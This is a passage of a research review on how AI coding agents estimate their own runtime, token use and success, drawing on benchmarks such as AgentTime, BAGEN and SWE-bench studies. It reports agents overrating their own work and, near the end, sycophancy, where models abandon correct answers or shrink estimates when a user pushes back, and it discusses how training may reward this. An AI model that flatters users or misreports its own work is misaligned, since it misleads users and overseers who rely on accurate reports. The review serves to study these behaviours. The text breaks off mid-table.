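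A better test would use pairs of tasks that take the agent equally long but take people very different amounts of time. For a programmer, renaming something in five hundred files is tedious but easy, while a sixty-line fix to code that runs several operations at once can take a day. If an agent needs ten minutes for each, its forecasts should be about the same if it bases them on its own speed, but much longer for the fix if it starts from human effort. The referent experiment doesn't report this comparison.

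### Plans that name no worker

Every version of the question in the referent experiment named a worker, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a request names none, as is usual with requests for plans. Fable and Sol might separate human from machine time when a question requires it, but still estimate in human time when they write a document that normally describes a human team.

The wording of a plan could make an agent more likely to quote human working time. A plan with separate phases for the database, the server and the interface resembles the schedules that teams write for themselves. Besides coding, those schedules allow time for reviews, meetings and waiting for colleagues. Epoch AI told its models to leave out all three because it wanted only hands-on engineering time. A project plan has no such instruction, so its estimate in weeks may include a lot of time when nobody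 would be working on the feature.

Human hands-on time alone probably can't explain the most extreme plans. Three or four times AgentTime's median forecast of 15 minutes is an hour at most, far less than three weeks. The comparison is loose, because AgentTime includes exam questions and errands that a person could also finish quickly. A feature that changes three parts of an application may take a person much longer. The LuaJIT task shows that the models' estimates for a person can be hundreds of times their estimates for themselves. But a gap that large was extreme among the tasks in the experiment, and explaining the anecdotes this way would require it for fairly ordinary features. Allowing for meetings and waiting could explain part of the difference, as could overestimating how long people take.

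A test of whether plans quote human time would need to compare a plan's schedule with both the agent's direct forecast for the same feature and its estimate, from a third session, of how long a skilled human would take. If plans quote human time, the schedule should be close to the human estimate. In that case, adding "you will do all of this work yourself" to the request for a plan should shorten the schedule sharply, before any user objects.

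## The view that agents cannot know their own speed

An agent may understand that a question is about its own work and still be unable to answer it. Garikaparthi argues that this is normal, because a language model never receives the information it would need. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* likewise argues that models have learned facts about how long things take but have no experience of their own speed.

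### What reaches the model

A language model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words) in a fixed order, but the order does not show how much time passed between them. Two neighbouring tokens may be milliseconds apart, or three days apart if the user went home for the weekend. The model has learned from its training text roughly how long tasks take people, and a harness can write the current time into the prompt. According to Garikaparthi, the model still has no access to its own speed or to how much time has passed since it began its answer.

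That speed depends on the hardware, the network and how many other requests the servers are handling. In Garikaparthi's example, a model writes 200 tokens of code in 4 seconds on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, 8 seconds through a company's API with some network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model. The prompt and the code could be identical in all three cases, although the speeds are 50, 25 and 10 tokens a second.

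For an agent that also uses tools, the time has three ingredients:

working time = tokens written / tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

Garikaparthi's argument is mainly about tokens per second. It also applies to waiting time, because the model cannot observe in advance how long a test suite, another agent or a user will take.

The speed can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Fast mode* describes a setting that makes a model generate up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second. The API reports the speed to the calling program only with the finished answer, too late for any forecast in that answer. The time saved depends on the work. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, generating text took about 40% of the response time, so writing 2.5 times faster would shorten a response by about a quarter. On the ProgramBench runs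 in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, thinking and writing took more than 80% of the time, so the same speedup would save about half. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work whether agents would forecast better if they knew their generation speed or ran on much faster servers.

The same problem arises in time-critical tests. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a simulated world keeps moving while the model thinks. With an ordinary clock, the timing of the model's actions depends partly on the servers, so the benchmark also offers a "token clock", on which each token takes a fixed amount of simulated time. The benchmark's designers set this conversion rate between tokens and time, which a deployed model does not have.

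The number of tokens differs from speed because the model itself produces the tokens. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) studied small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict how many tokens of a response remained. The probe beat statistical baselines across seven datasets. When a model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to retract a step, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In one model, pushing the internal activity along the direction the probe had found made the answers longer.

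Some information about a response's length therefore exists inside the model before it finishes writing. A probe can read that information, but the model may not be able to report it when asked. An agent's run is also much longer than a single response and may include hundreds of tool calls whose output nobody has seen yet.

### Choosing the slower of two tasks

An agent can judge which of two tasks will take it longer without knowing its speed. If the same model does both on the same server, the task that needs more tokens takes longer, whatever the speed. Garikaparthi gave the four models from the main experiment descriptions of two tasks and asked which would take "YOU (the AI)" longer.

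On randomly chosen pairs, the models were nearly always right, but one task in these pairs often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs. In five, the times were within 5% of each other. Ten combined different kinds of task that took similar amounts of time. In the remaining eleven "counter-intuitive" pairs, the task Garikaparthi had labelled as more complex took less time.

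| Correct answers | Counter-intuitive (11) | Near-identical (5) | Different kinds (10) | All (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Expected from guessing | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-5's score of 2 out of 11 pairs is the result people quote. Random guessing would score that low about 3.3% of the time, but if all four models tested were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 12%. GPT-5 got 10 of the other 15 pairs right.

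Several of the eleven pairs have no clear right answer. In four of them the two times differ by less than 8%, and in one they are 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. In another, the listed times give the opposite order to the one Garikaparthi chose by a majority of six runs. Each task also has only one listed time, although the four models ran on different hardware and the slower task in a pair may not be the same for every model.

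The other pairs are more informative, since six have gaps of more than a third. FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while a task about swapping two variables took 20.3. Garikaparthi found that the harder tasks in these pairs tended to have short, tightly defined answers, while the easier ones let the model write freely. GPT-5 seems to have judged by difficulty, although the time depended on the amount of writing.

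A missing clock does not explain that failure to predict length. The experiment also deliberately excludes pairs in which the harder task takes longer. On random pairs, assuming that the harder task takes longer apparently works very well, so the experiment is better evidence of how GPT-5 judges duration than of GPT-5 having no idea.

### Recall after the task

A model that has just finished a task no longer has to predict how much it will write. Garikaparthi showed each model the task and its own response, without timestamps, and asked how long the response had taken to generate. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo's estimate of 30 seconds was close to its actual 27, but its estimates did not correlate with the actual times across tasks. The models were also no better at picking the slower of two tasks after doing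 both.

Garikaparthi describes recall as worse than forecasting on the six tasks with tools. This is true of GPT-4o, which estimated 30 seconds or less for its four ten-minute runs. But those runs seem to have got stuck, and the final response is a poor record of what happened in them. GPT-5's estimates after the work ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual time. Its deviation, calculated from the published ratios, was about 7 after the work and 9 before it, so its recall was bad but no worse than its forecasts, though a difference this small means little with six tasks.

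### Taking the evidence away in stages

A coding agent usually has more to go on than the task and its final answer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used finished runs of 23 AgentTime tasks to test how much this extra information helps it estimate its time. Ten tasks came from CORE-Bench, where the agent reproduces the results of published papers; three from TUA-Bench, which covers general terminal work; and ten from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the agent answers from memory. The agents had worked without a time limit. The researchers then asked each one "How long did it take you to complete this task?", twice in each of five conditions.

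| Condition | What the agent could see | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Its finished session | The usual ones, plus one that returns the elapsed time |
| Native | Its finished session | The usual ones |
| Context-only | Its finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the log | None |
| Scrubbed | The same transcript without timestamps, other time cues or hidden reasoning | None |

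The agents' answers were almost exact when they had the elapsed-time tool. Removing that tool, then all tools, then the harness changed the errors very little. The errors grew much larger with the scrubbed transcript, where Sol's deviation rose from 1.07 to 5.38 and the other two agents' deviations rose to about 2.6.

The science questions account for much of this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also report the deviations without them, so a reader can use the two sets of figures to estimate the size of the errors on the science questions.

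| Deviation with scrubbed transcripts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 tasks | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 13 tasks without the science questions | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 science questions (calculated) | about 24 | about 6 | about 4 |

An agent that answers a question from memory spends nearly all of its time on reasoning, which the provider hides. Scrubbing removes the reasoning and the timestamps, leaving little more than a question and a short answer. The transcript then looks much the same whether the agent thought for ten seconds or ten minutes. In the other 13 tasks, the commands and their output remain, and an agent can judge from these that a lot of work took place.

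The figures that exclude the questions are more relevant to coding work. Even with no explicit evidence of time, the agents' estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though most of these tasks come from a single benchmark. The scrubbing removed both timestamps and reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the added error came from the missing timestamps.

The agents also differed in how readily they guessed. In 29 of 46 cases, Astra's first reply to a scrubbed transcript contained no number, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Sol gave a number every time, and its estimates were the least accurate.

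Unscrubbed transcripts contain many indications of time. A test program prints "Finished in 2.34s", a file listing shows when each file last changed, and a build log has a timestamp on every line. An agent that lists the same folder early and late in its run can work out how long it has been running. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found many agents searching their own transcripts for this kind of information.

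An agent could also judge its runtime by the length of the transcript. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that the agents' estimates still correlated with runtime at 0.4 after the researchers controlled for transcript length, which would mean that the agents also used something else. The later paper leaves open whether the reports add any information beyond transcript length.

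Waiting adds almost no text to a transcript, so pauses can help test whether agents judge time by the amount of text. The same blog post examined AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents work together on computers. The agents reported their working time correctly when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 pauses in which they had chosen to stay idle, the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled, which is consistent with judging time by the amount of text.

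### From tokens to seconds

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models do judge time this way. Their "Token-Time Hypothesis" is that a model treats tokens as units of time and infers how much time has passed from the amount of text:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

The length of a user's message is almost useless for estimating elapsed time, because a user may think for ten minutes over one line or paste a whole file in a second. A model generates its own text at a more regular rate, at least while server speed is steady.

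In their main test, Wang and colleagues gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. Without further hints, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. But the prompt stated that the same model wrote both answers at a constant speed, so the models only had to identify the longer text. The experiment shows that models connect longer text with more time, but it does not test whether they can estimate how many seconds a token takes.

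This also reconciles the result with GPT-5's poor score on Garikaparthi's pairs. In both experiments, models had to judge which of two pieces of work takes longer, but the models in Wang and colleagues' test could see the finished answers, while GPT-5 had to predict how long its answers would be.

In another version, false timestamps showed the longer answer taking less time, and the correct choice was to go by the timestamps. Two models trained to reason at length chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The two smallest models usually went by the length of the text instead. They chose correctly 27% and 48% of the time, and only 13% and 16% when the prompt also included token counts.

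Wang and colleagues also found that when users said they were in a hurry, models wrote less, by an average of 5.5% to 10.6% on three sets of questions. They acknowledge that this could just be because "quick" and "brief" are close in meaning. A model can shorten its answer without being able to estimate how many seconds that saves.

### Having a timestamp and using it

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models act on elapsed time when nobody asks them about it. The researchers wrote conversations in which an agent had looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user returned later with a related question. Human annotators decided whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. After ten minutes, for example, a share price will be out of date but a regulation probably won't be. The researchers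 kept the 3,016 cases in which the annotators clearly agreed and tested 18 models on them.

Random choices would have scored 50%. Without timestamps, the models had no way of knowing how much time had passed, and the best scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often in every kind of case, including those where the annotators saw no need. Telling the models how long the gap was made little difference.

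The models' written reasoning suggests why. Cheng and colleagues searched the reasoning of six versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, as if they were using the number of turns to judge how old the information was.

These results seem to conflict with the AgentTime experiment, where agents used time evidence very well. The AgentTime models are newer, which may partly explain the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked directly about time, which prompts an agent to look for clock readings, while Cheng and colleagues asked about share prices and left the models to realise that time mattered. An agent writing a project plan must also realise this without being told, so it may never consult a clock even when one is available.

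Knowing the current time is not enough to forecast how long a task will take. Claude Code and Codex can both read the time by running a command, but their forecasts in AgentTime were still well off. To turn clock readings into a forecast, an agent would need a record of how long similar work had taken it before.

### What a missing speed can explain

Agents have evidently learned something about how long their work takes, since the forecasts in AgentTime grow nearly in proportion to the actual runtimes, though much of that may be only recognising kinds of task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn how long tools usually take from training data full of timestamped tool calls, and may also make assumptions about their own generation speed, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

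Garikaparthi's own data also suggest that Qwen3-8B's forecasts accounted for most of the extra time added by its optional thinking mode. With thinking on, the model wrote three to five times as many tokens and took correspondingly longer. Its median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59, and Garikaparthi concludes that the forecasts leave out thinking time. But if the forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio should have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26, so they must have risen too, perhaps two- to fourfold. This calculation is rough because it uses medians.

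Ignorance of speed also does not easily explain why agents' forecasts are usually too long. A model that always answered "nine seconds" in the 200-token example would forecast more than twice the actual time on the A100, about the right time through the API and less than half the actual time on the consumer card. Across many models and servers, ignorance of speed should therefore produce some forecasts that are too long and others that are too short. A single agent on a single server would be off by a fairly steady factor, but its forecasts could as easily be too short as too long.

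The recall experiment largely fits this pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and OLMo gave similar answers of 42, 32 and 30 seconds, but took 8, 19 and 27 seconds. OLMo's answer was nearly right because OLMo was the slowest. In AgentTime, too, the three agents had the same median forecast but different median runtimes. Not knowing its speed can explain why an agent's guess doesn't adjust to the system it runs on, but not why the guess suits a slower worker than most of today's agents.

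*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* states, without giving figures, that agents tend to underestimate how fast they generate text, which would make their time estimates too long. The underestimate could come from text about older, slower models. Basing estimates on how long people take to do the work would also make them too long.

A mistaken belief about generation speed might explain estimates that are off by a factor of two or three, but not the weeks in project plans. Suppose the agent in the usual complaint spent all eleven minutes generating text at 50 tokens a second. To estimate three forty-hour weeks only because it was wrong about its speed, it would have to believe that it writes one token every thirteen seconds, which is far slower than a person types.

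## Tokens, budgets and quality, where agents err the other way

Researchers have tested how agents estimate the computation they need, warn about jobs that are going badly and rate their own work, and the agents mostly erred towards too little caution. This is evidence against another possible explanation for long time estimates, that agents are cautious in general. A model trained not to overpromise might give long time estimates, but it should also overestimate the computation it needs, warn early and rate its own work modestly.

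### Predicting tokens before the work

Companies usually charge for a model's work by the token, so users have reason to want a forecast of the bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can provide one. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with the project's code and tests. Eight models attempted each problem four times in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

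When making a prediction, each model could still use its tools to read the code and run the existing tests, but it had to return a token estimate instead of a fix. It divided the work into phases and gave separate figures for the input tokens it would read and the output tokens it would write. The prompt included a worked example that ended with an estimate of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens.

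The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best predictions explained about 15% of the variation. Most models did worse on input tokens than on output tokens, though Kimi-K2 reached 0.38 on input. All eight models underestimated both. The shortfall was largest for input, where predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

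The worked example could have caused these underestimates by anchoring the models to a figure that was too low for problems that use many tokens. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without it, using Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably. Their predictions fell even further below actual use, so if the example had anchored the models at all, it had raised their estimates. The correlations also dropped, to between 0.12 and 0.21.

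Examining the code more closely did not reliably improve predictions either. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task, yet Sonnet 4.5 predicted better while spending only about a third of the task's cost. GPT-5.2's predictions correlated moderately with actual costs, and it spent less than 6% of the task's cost on making them.

### Why the total is hard to predict

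Input tokens accumulate because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again in every round. If each round adds c tokens to the conversation and the agent works for n rounds, the model reads

total input = c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1) / 2

With 2,000 new tokens a round, thirty rounds produce a conversation of 60,000 tokens, but the model reads 930,000 tokens in total. Sixty rounds double the conversation's length but raise total input to 3.66 million tokens, almost four times as many. An agent that predicts half as many rounds as it needs will therefore predict about half of its output but only about a quarter of its input.

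This rereading is the main reason agents use so many more tokens than chatbots. In the data from Bai and colleagues, a coding task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Providers store text a model has already processed and charge much less when the model rereads it. But agents reread so much that, in a case study of Sonnet 4.5, stored text was still the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work.

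The number of rounds also varies between attempts. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. In the high-token runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Success rates rose slightly from the lowest-token run to the next, then levelled off. Presumably, an early wrong guess about the cause of a bug can lead to a long search that another run avoids, and inspecting the code beforehand won't show which will happen.

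Random variation between runs doesn't easily explain the low predictions, though. It makes any forecast less accurate, but an agent that knew its typical token use would predict too many tokens on some runs and too few on others.

How hard a problem looks to a person only weakly predicts how many tokens an agent will use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. Bai and colleagues compared three groups of problems (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour) with the tokens that agents used. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems in the shortest group took more tokens than the average for the longest group, and 11% of those in the longest group took fewer than the average for the shortest.

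An agent may read dozens of files to find a faulty line that a person who knows the project can go straight to. It may also already know the solution to a problem that would take a person hours to research. An agent that scaled its token forecast to human effort would therefore often rank problems in the wrong order. The groups are coarse and based on estimated rather than measured times, so the true relationship between human effort and token use could be somewhat stronger.

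### How much of the budget is left

An agent should find it easier to predict its token use once it has started, because it can see how much it has used so far. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task: Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), questions that required several searches, SWE-bench problems, and a simulated distribution business with limits on money, weeks and warehouse space.

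The researchers first recorded each model's run, then replayed it one turn at a time, showing the model everything up to that point and what each turn had used. At every turn the model had to give a range for what it would still need, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, the answers could not affect it.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. On the SWE-bench runs that succeeded, the true figure fell within the range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. Forgetting that agents reread their history cannot fully explain the low estimates, because Lin and colleagues left the reused history out of the SWE-bench token counts they showed the models.

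The test's design may have caused part of the bias. A model that gives a range is predicting that the run will fit the budget. If the run goes over, any range within the budget will be too low. On SWE-bench, the researchers based the budget on the median for each set of runs, so a large share presumably exceeded it. But a pilot study, which asked for a single number before the first turn, also found more low estimates than high ones on the puzzles and the search questions.

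The models were slow to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late and patchy warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would save 28% of the tokens spent on failed runs for Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other three models in between. False alarms would lower success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are larger than the late warnings suggest, probably because a single alarm stops a run even if the model would have reversed its answer a turn later. They may also be larger than a user would see, because the researchers made half of the business runs count as failures by choosing targets or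 budgets that the recorded runs could not meet.

Training improved a small model's judgment of whether it could finish a task more than it improved the model's ranges. Qwen2.5-7B judged correctly whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle about 25% of the time before training on examples and about 90% afterwards. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after further training. The same method failed on SWE-bench, where the trained model gave no ranges that the researchers could score.

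### How agents rate their own work

In the early studies on rebuilding programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests that determined their real scores. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points on average, and their ratings had little to do with how well they had done on a particular program. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too highly, sometimes in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

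Opus 5's apparent caution could come from a habit of giving about the same rating every time. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, so its average rating must have been about 85%. Opus 5 passed 96.8%. An agent that always gave itself 85% would overrate Opus 4.8's work by 20 points and underrate Opus 5's by 12. Opus 4.8 had a similar habit when estimating time, where it usually forecast an hour and a half. But Opus 5 overrated its work on the source code of the PHP programming language. Both it and Sol recognised that the work had gone badly and guessed about 70%, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

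Agents are also overconfident when the result is simply right or wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write solutions to 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that often requires changes to several files. New sessions of the same models then estimated the chance of success, either from part of the recorded run or from the finished code change.

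| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the finished change | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Opus 4.5's estimate three quarters of the way through was the only one below the actual success rate. Its confidence fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), so the lower estimate was not a sign of better judgement. The models became confident again when shown the finished change, perhaps because plausible-looking code hides the trouble the agent had writing it. They could barely tell good changes from bad ones, and would have rated a success above a failure 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

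Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex then lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed changes and 11 on successful ones. Its average estimate became more accurate, but it got no better at recognising failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, though with 100 problems the difference could be due to chance.

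More recent work by Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, points the same way. Agents had to solve four problems in astronomy and genomics by finding and running a suitable specialist model, and in half of the settings they also had to state the score they expected. On average, they expected higher scores than they achieved. Reasoning before each step made almost no difference to this error, but a full recipe for the task reduced it sharply, as did a tool that scored their answer before they submitted it. An agent with that tool can read off its score, just as it could read off its runtime from AgentTime's elapsed-time tool.

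Scores were also hard to predict because they differed between runs of the same setup. These differences made up about 54% of the variation in scores among runs that made a real attempt. A forecast made before the work starts cannot account for them, but random variation alone would not make agents expect scores that are too high.

### Too many minutes, too few tokens

| What the agent estimates | Usual error | Evidence |
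|---|---|---|
| Minutes it will need | Too many | Three agents, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |
| Tokens for the whole task | Too few | Eight models, Bai and colleagues |
| Budget still needed during a run | Too little | Five models, Lin and colleagues |
| Chance that its code is right | Too high | Three models, Kaddour and colleagues |
| Its own test score | Too high for three agents, too low for Opus 5 | Four agents, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |

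General caution cannot explain this pattern. If agents padded their estimates to be safe, they would overestimate the tokens they need as well as the minutes, and they would underestimate their chances of success.

These studies mostly tested different models on different tasks, which might explain some of the contrast. The results for GPT-5 make that less likely. Garikaparthi found that its time forecasts were typically about six times too long, while Bai and colleagues found that its token forecasts were too low. The tasks and harnesses still differed, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of one agent's time and token forecasts on the same tasks.

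The two errors do not strictly contradict each other. Most of an agent's tokens are input it has already read, and rereading stored text takes far less time than writing new text. An agent that left rereading out of its estimate could predict far too few tokens and still predict too many minutes. But the models also predicted too few output tokens, and writing those takes up much of an agent's working time.

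Suppose an agent did calculate its minutes from its output tokens, and waiting for tools played no part. Then

assumed time per token / actual time per token = time forecast ratio / token forecast ratio

where the token forecast ratio is predicted tokens divided by actual tokens. An agent that expected three times the minutes and half the tokens would have to believe that it writes six times more slowly than it does. It is more plausible that agents produce the two figures separately, without checking one against the other.

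If so, the errors may differ because the training text differs. It includes a great deal about how many hours software work takes people, which would push models' time forecasts up. It probably includes much less about how many tokens an agent uses, and the token counts it does include may often be for single prompts and chatbot answers, which are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than an agent's run. A model that started from those counts would forecast far too few tokens. Both forecasts would then be wrong because the model starts from a familiar case that does not match its own work.

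This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5's estimates of human working time from short ticket descriptions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times. Its predictions of its own output tokens had a correlation of only 0.39, even after it had explored the code. The comparison is rough because the first correlation is on a logarithmic scale and the tasks were different. The worked example in the token study also fits the hypothesis, since models given one realistic figure underestimated less and their predictions had higher correlations. But the example also showed them how to make the estimate, which may have helped just as much.

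The results from Lin and colleagues are harder to explain by a missing sense of scale, because their models had the token count of each earlier turn and their forecasts were still too low. The forecasts may have left out wrong turns and repeated edits, which would be a form of the planning fallacy. That would explain both the low token forecasts and the high expectations of success. It would not explain the long time forecasts, unless the agent gave each step the time that a person would need.

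An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking one agent, in separate sessions, to predict its minutes, output tokens and number of tool calls for the same tasks. If agents expect runs to go more smoothly than they do, they should predict too few tool calls, and their token forecasts should be about right for the runs that do go smoothly. If they mainly lack evidence about their own token use, showing them a few records of similar past runs should correct their token forecasts, even for runs that go badly.

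Agents tend to overestimate time and underestimate tokens, so comparing the two forecasts can also help show why an agent changes an estimate when a user objects. Telling the agent that an estimate sounds too high should make a time forecast more accurate but a token forecast less accurate. If it lowers both by the same proportion, it is probably responding to the complaint, because a better understanding of its own work would lead it to raise the token estimate.

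## The view that agents shrink estimates to please the user

If an agent estimates three weeks for a task, the user replies "that's ridiculous," and the agent then offers two days, many people would call the change sycophancy. The user has shown displeasure but given no evidence about how fast the agent works. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways.

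If agents shrink estimates to please the user, an estimate that was already accurate or too short should fall as readily as an inflated one when the user calls it too long, and a user who calls an estimate too short should be able to raise it. The Replit exchange can't be used to test this view, because the estimate was inflated and the user also gave a reason for objecting.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of what happens to agents' time estimates when a user objects. The evidence comes from studies of factual answers, puzzles, personal choices and account balances, so it applies to time estimates only by analogy.

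### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the preference model. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the preference model gives agreement a higher score, and the assistant learns to agree.

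Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 systems. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

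The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. The researchers had it score answers to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

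The finished assistants backed down easily. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long obsolete, and a model can admit a mistake without changing its answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training makes the problem worse. In an idealised version, training reweights every possible answer according to its reward, the score from the preference model:

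new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose that every answer agreeing with a user's mistake earns a reward higher by Δ than every answer correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βΔ). If this multiplier is 3, a model that agreed half of the time will agree 75% of the time, but a model that agreed 1% of the time will still agree only about 3% of the time. Training therefore has the most effect where the model could have gone either way, and almost none where it was already confident. An agent's guess at its own working time is presumably closer to the uncertain case.

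They also used publicly available preference models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

### Giving way before preference training

Preference training may not cause most of the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that their model was sycophantic at the start of that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Across three tests, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

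In one of the three tests, which resembles a user objecting to an estimate, the model correctly answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then argues for a wrong answer. After pretraining alone, the three models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers. The released versions gave up 43% to 68%, and each gave up fewer than its pretrained version. The comparison is rough, because pretrained models often ramble and the researchers had to discard incoherent replies. Even so, the models gave up correct answers before anyone had trained them to win a user's approval. Perhaps they had learned from written conversations that people often correct a mistake when firmly told of it.

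Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much the same on a larger scale. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, mainly on short moral stories. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, had the user dispute it, and compared the result with a conversation in which the user made a neutral remark. Most of the models already yielded to the user's objection before fine-tuning. Later training raised or lowered the average, typically by about 11 percentage points.

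Later training had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. For the released Tülu 3 8B, predictions based on an earlier checkpoint from its preference training removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's behavior without pressure. Predictions based on a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Two models with the same average score can therefore give way on quite different questions, and an agent's score on facts or puzzles is weak evidence of whether it will change a time estimate under pressure.

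### Which answers models give up

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested which kinds of answers models abandon under pressure. They ran scripted conversations with eight current models, with reasoning switched off. Each conversation opened with one of 200 questions, and in the next three messages the user pushed a particular answer, starting with "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". There were 13 styles of pressure. In one, the user only repeated the claim. The others added something, such as a claim to expertise, a false reminder that the model had already agreed, or an expression of despair.

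Two other models graded the 103,939 replies. The main measure was how often the model's last reply endorsed the user's answer, excluding conversations in which the model had endorsed it from the start.

| Kind of question | Example of what the user pushed | Model gave in | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
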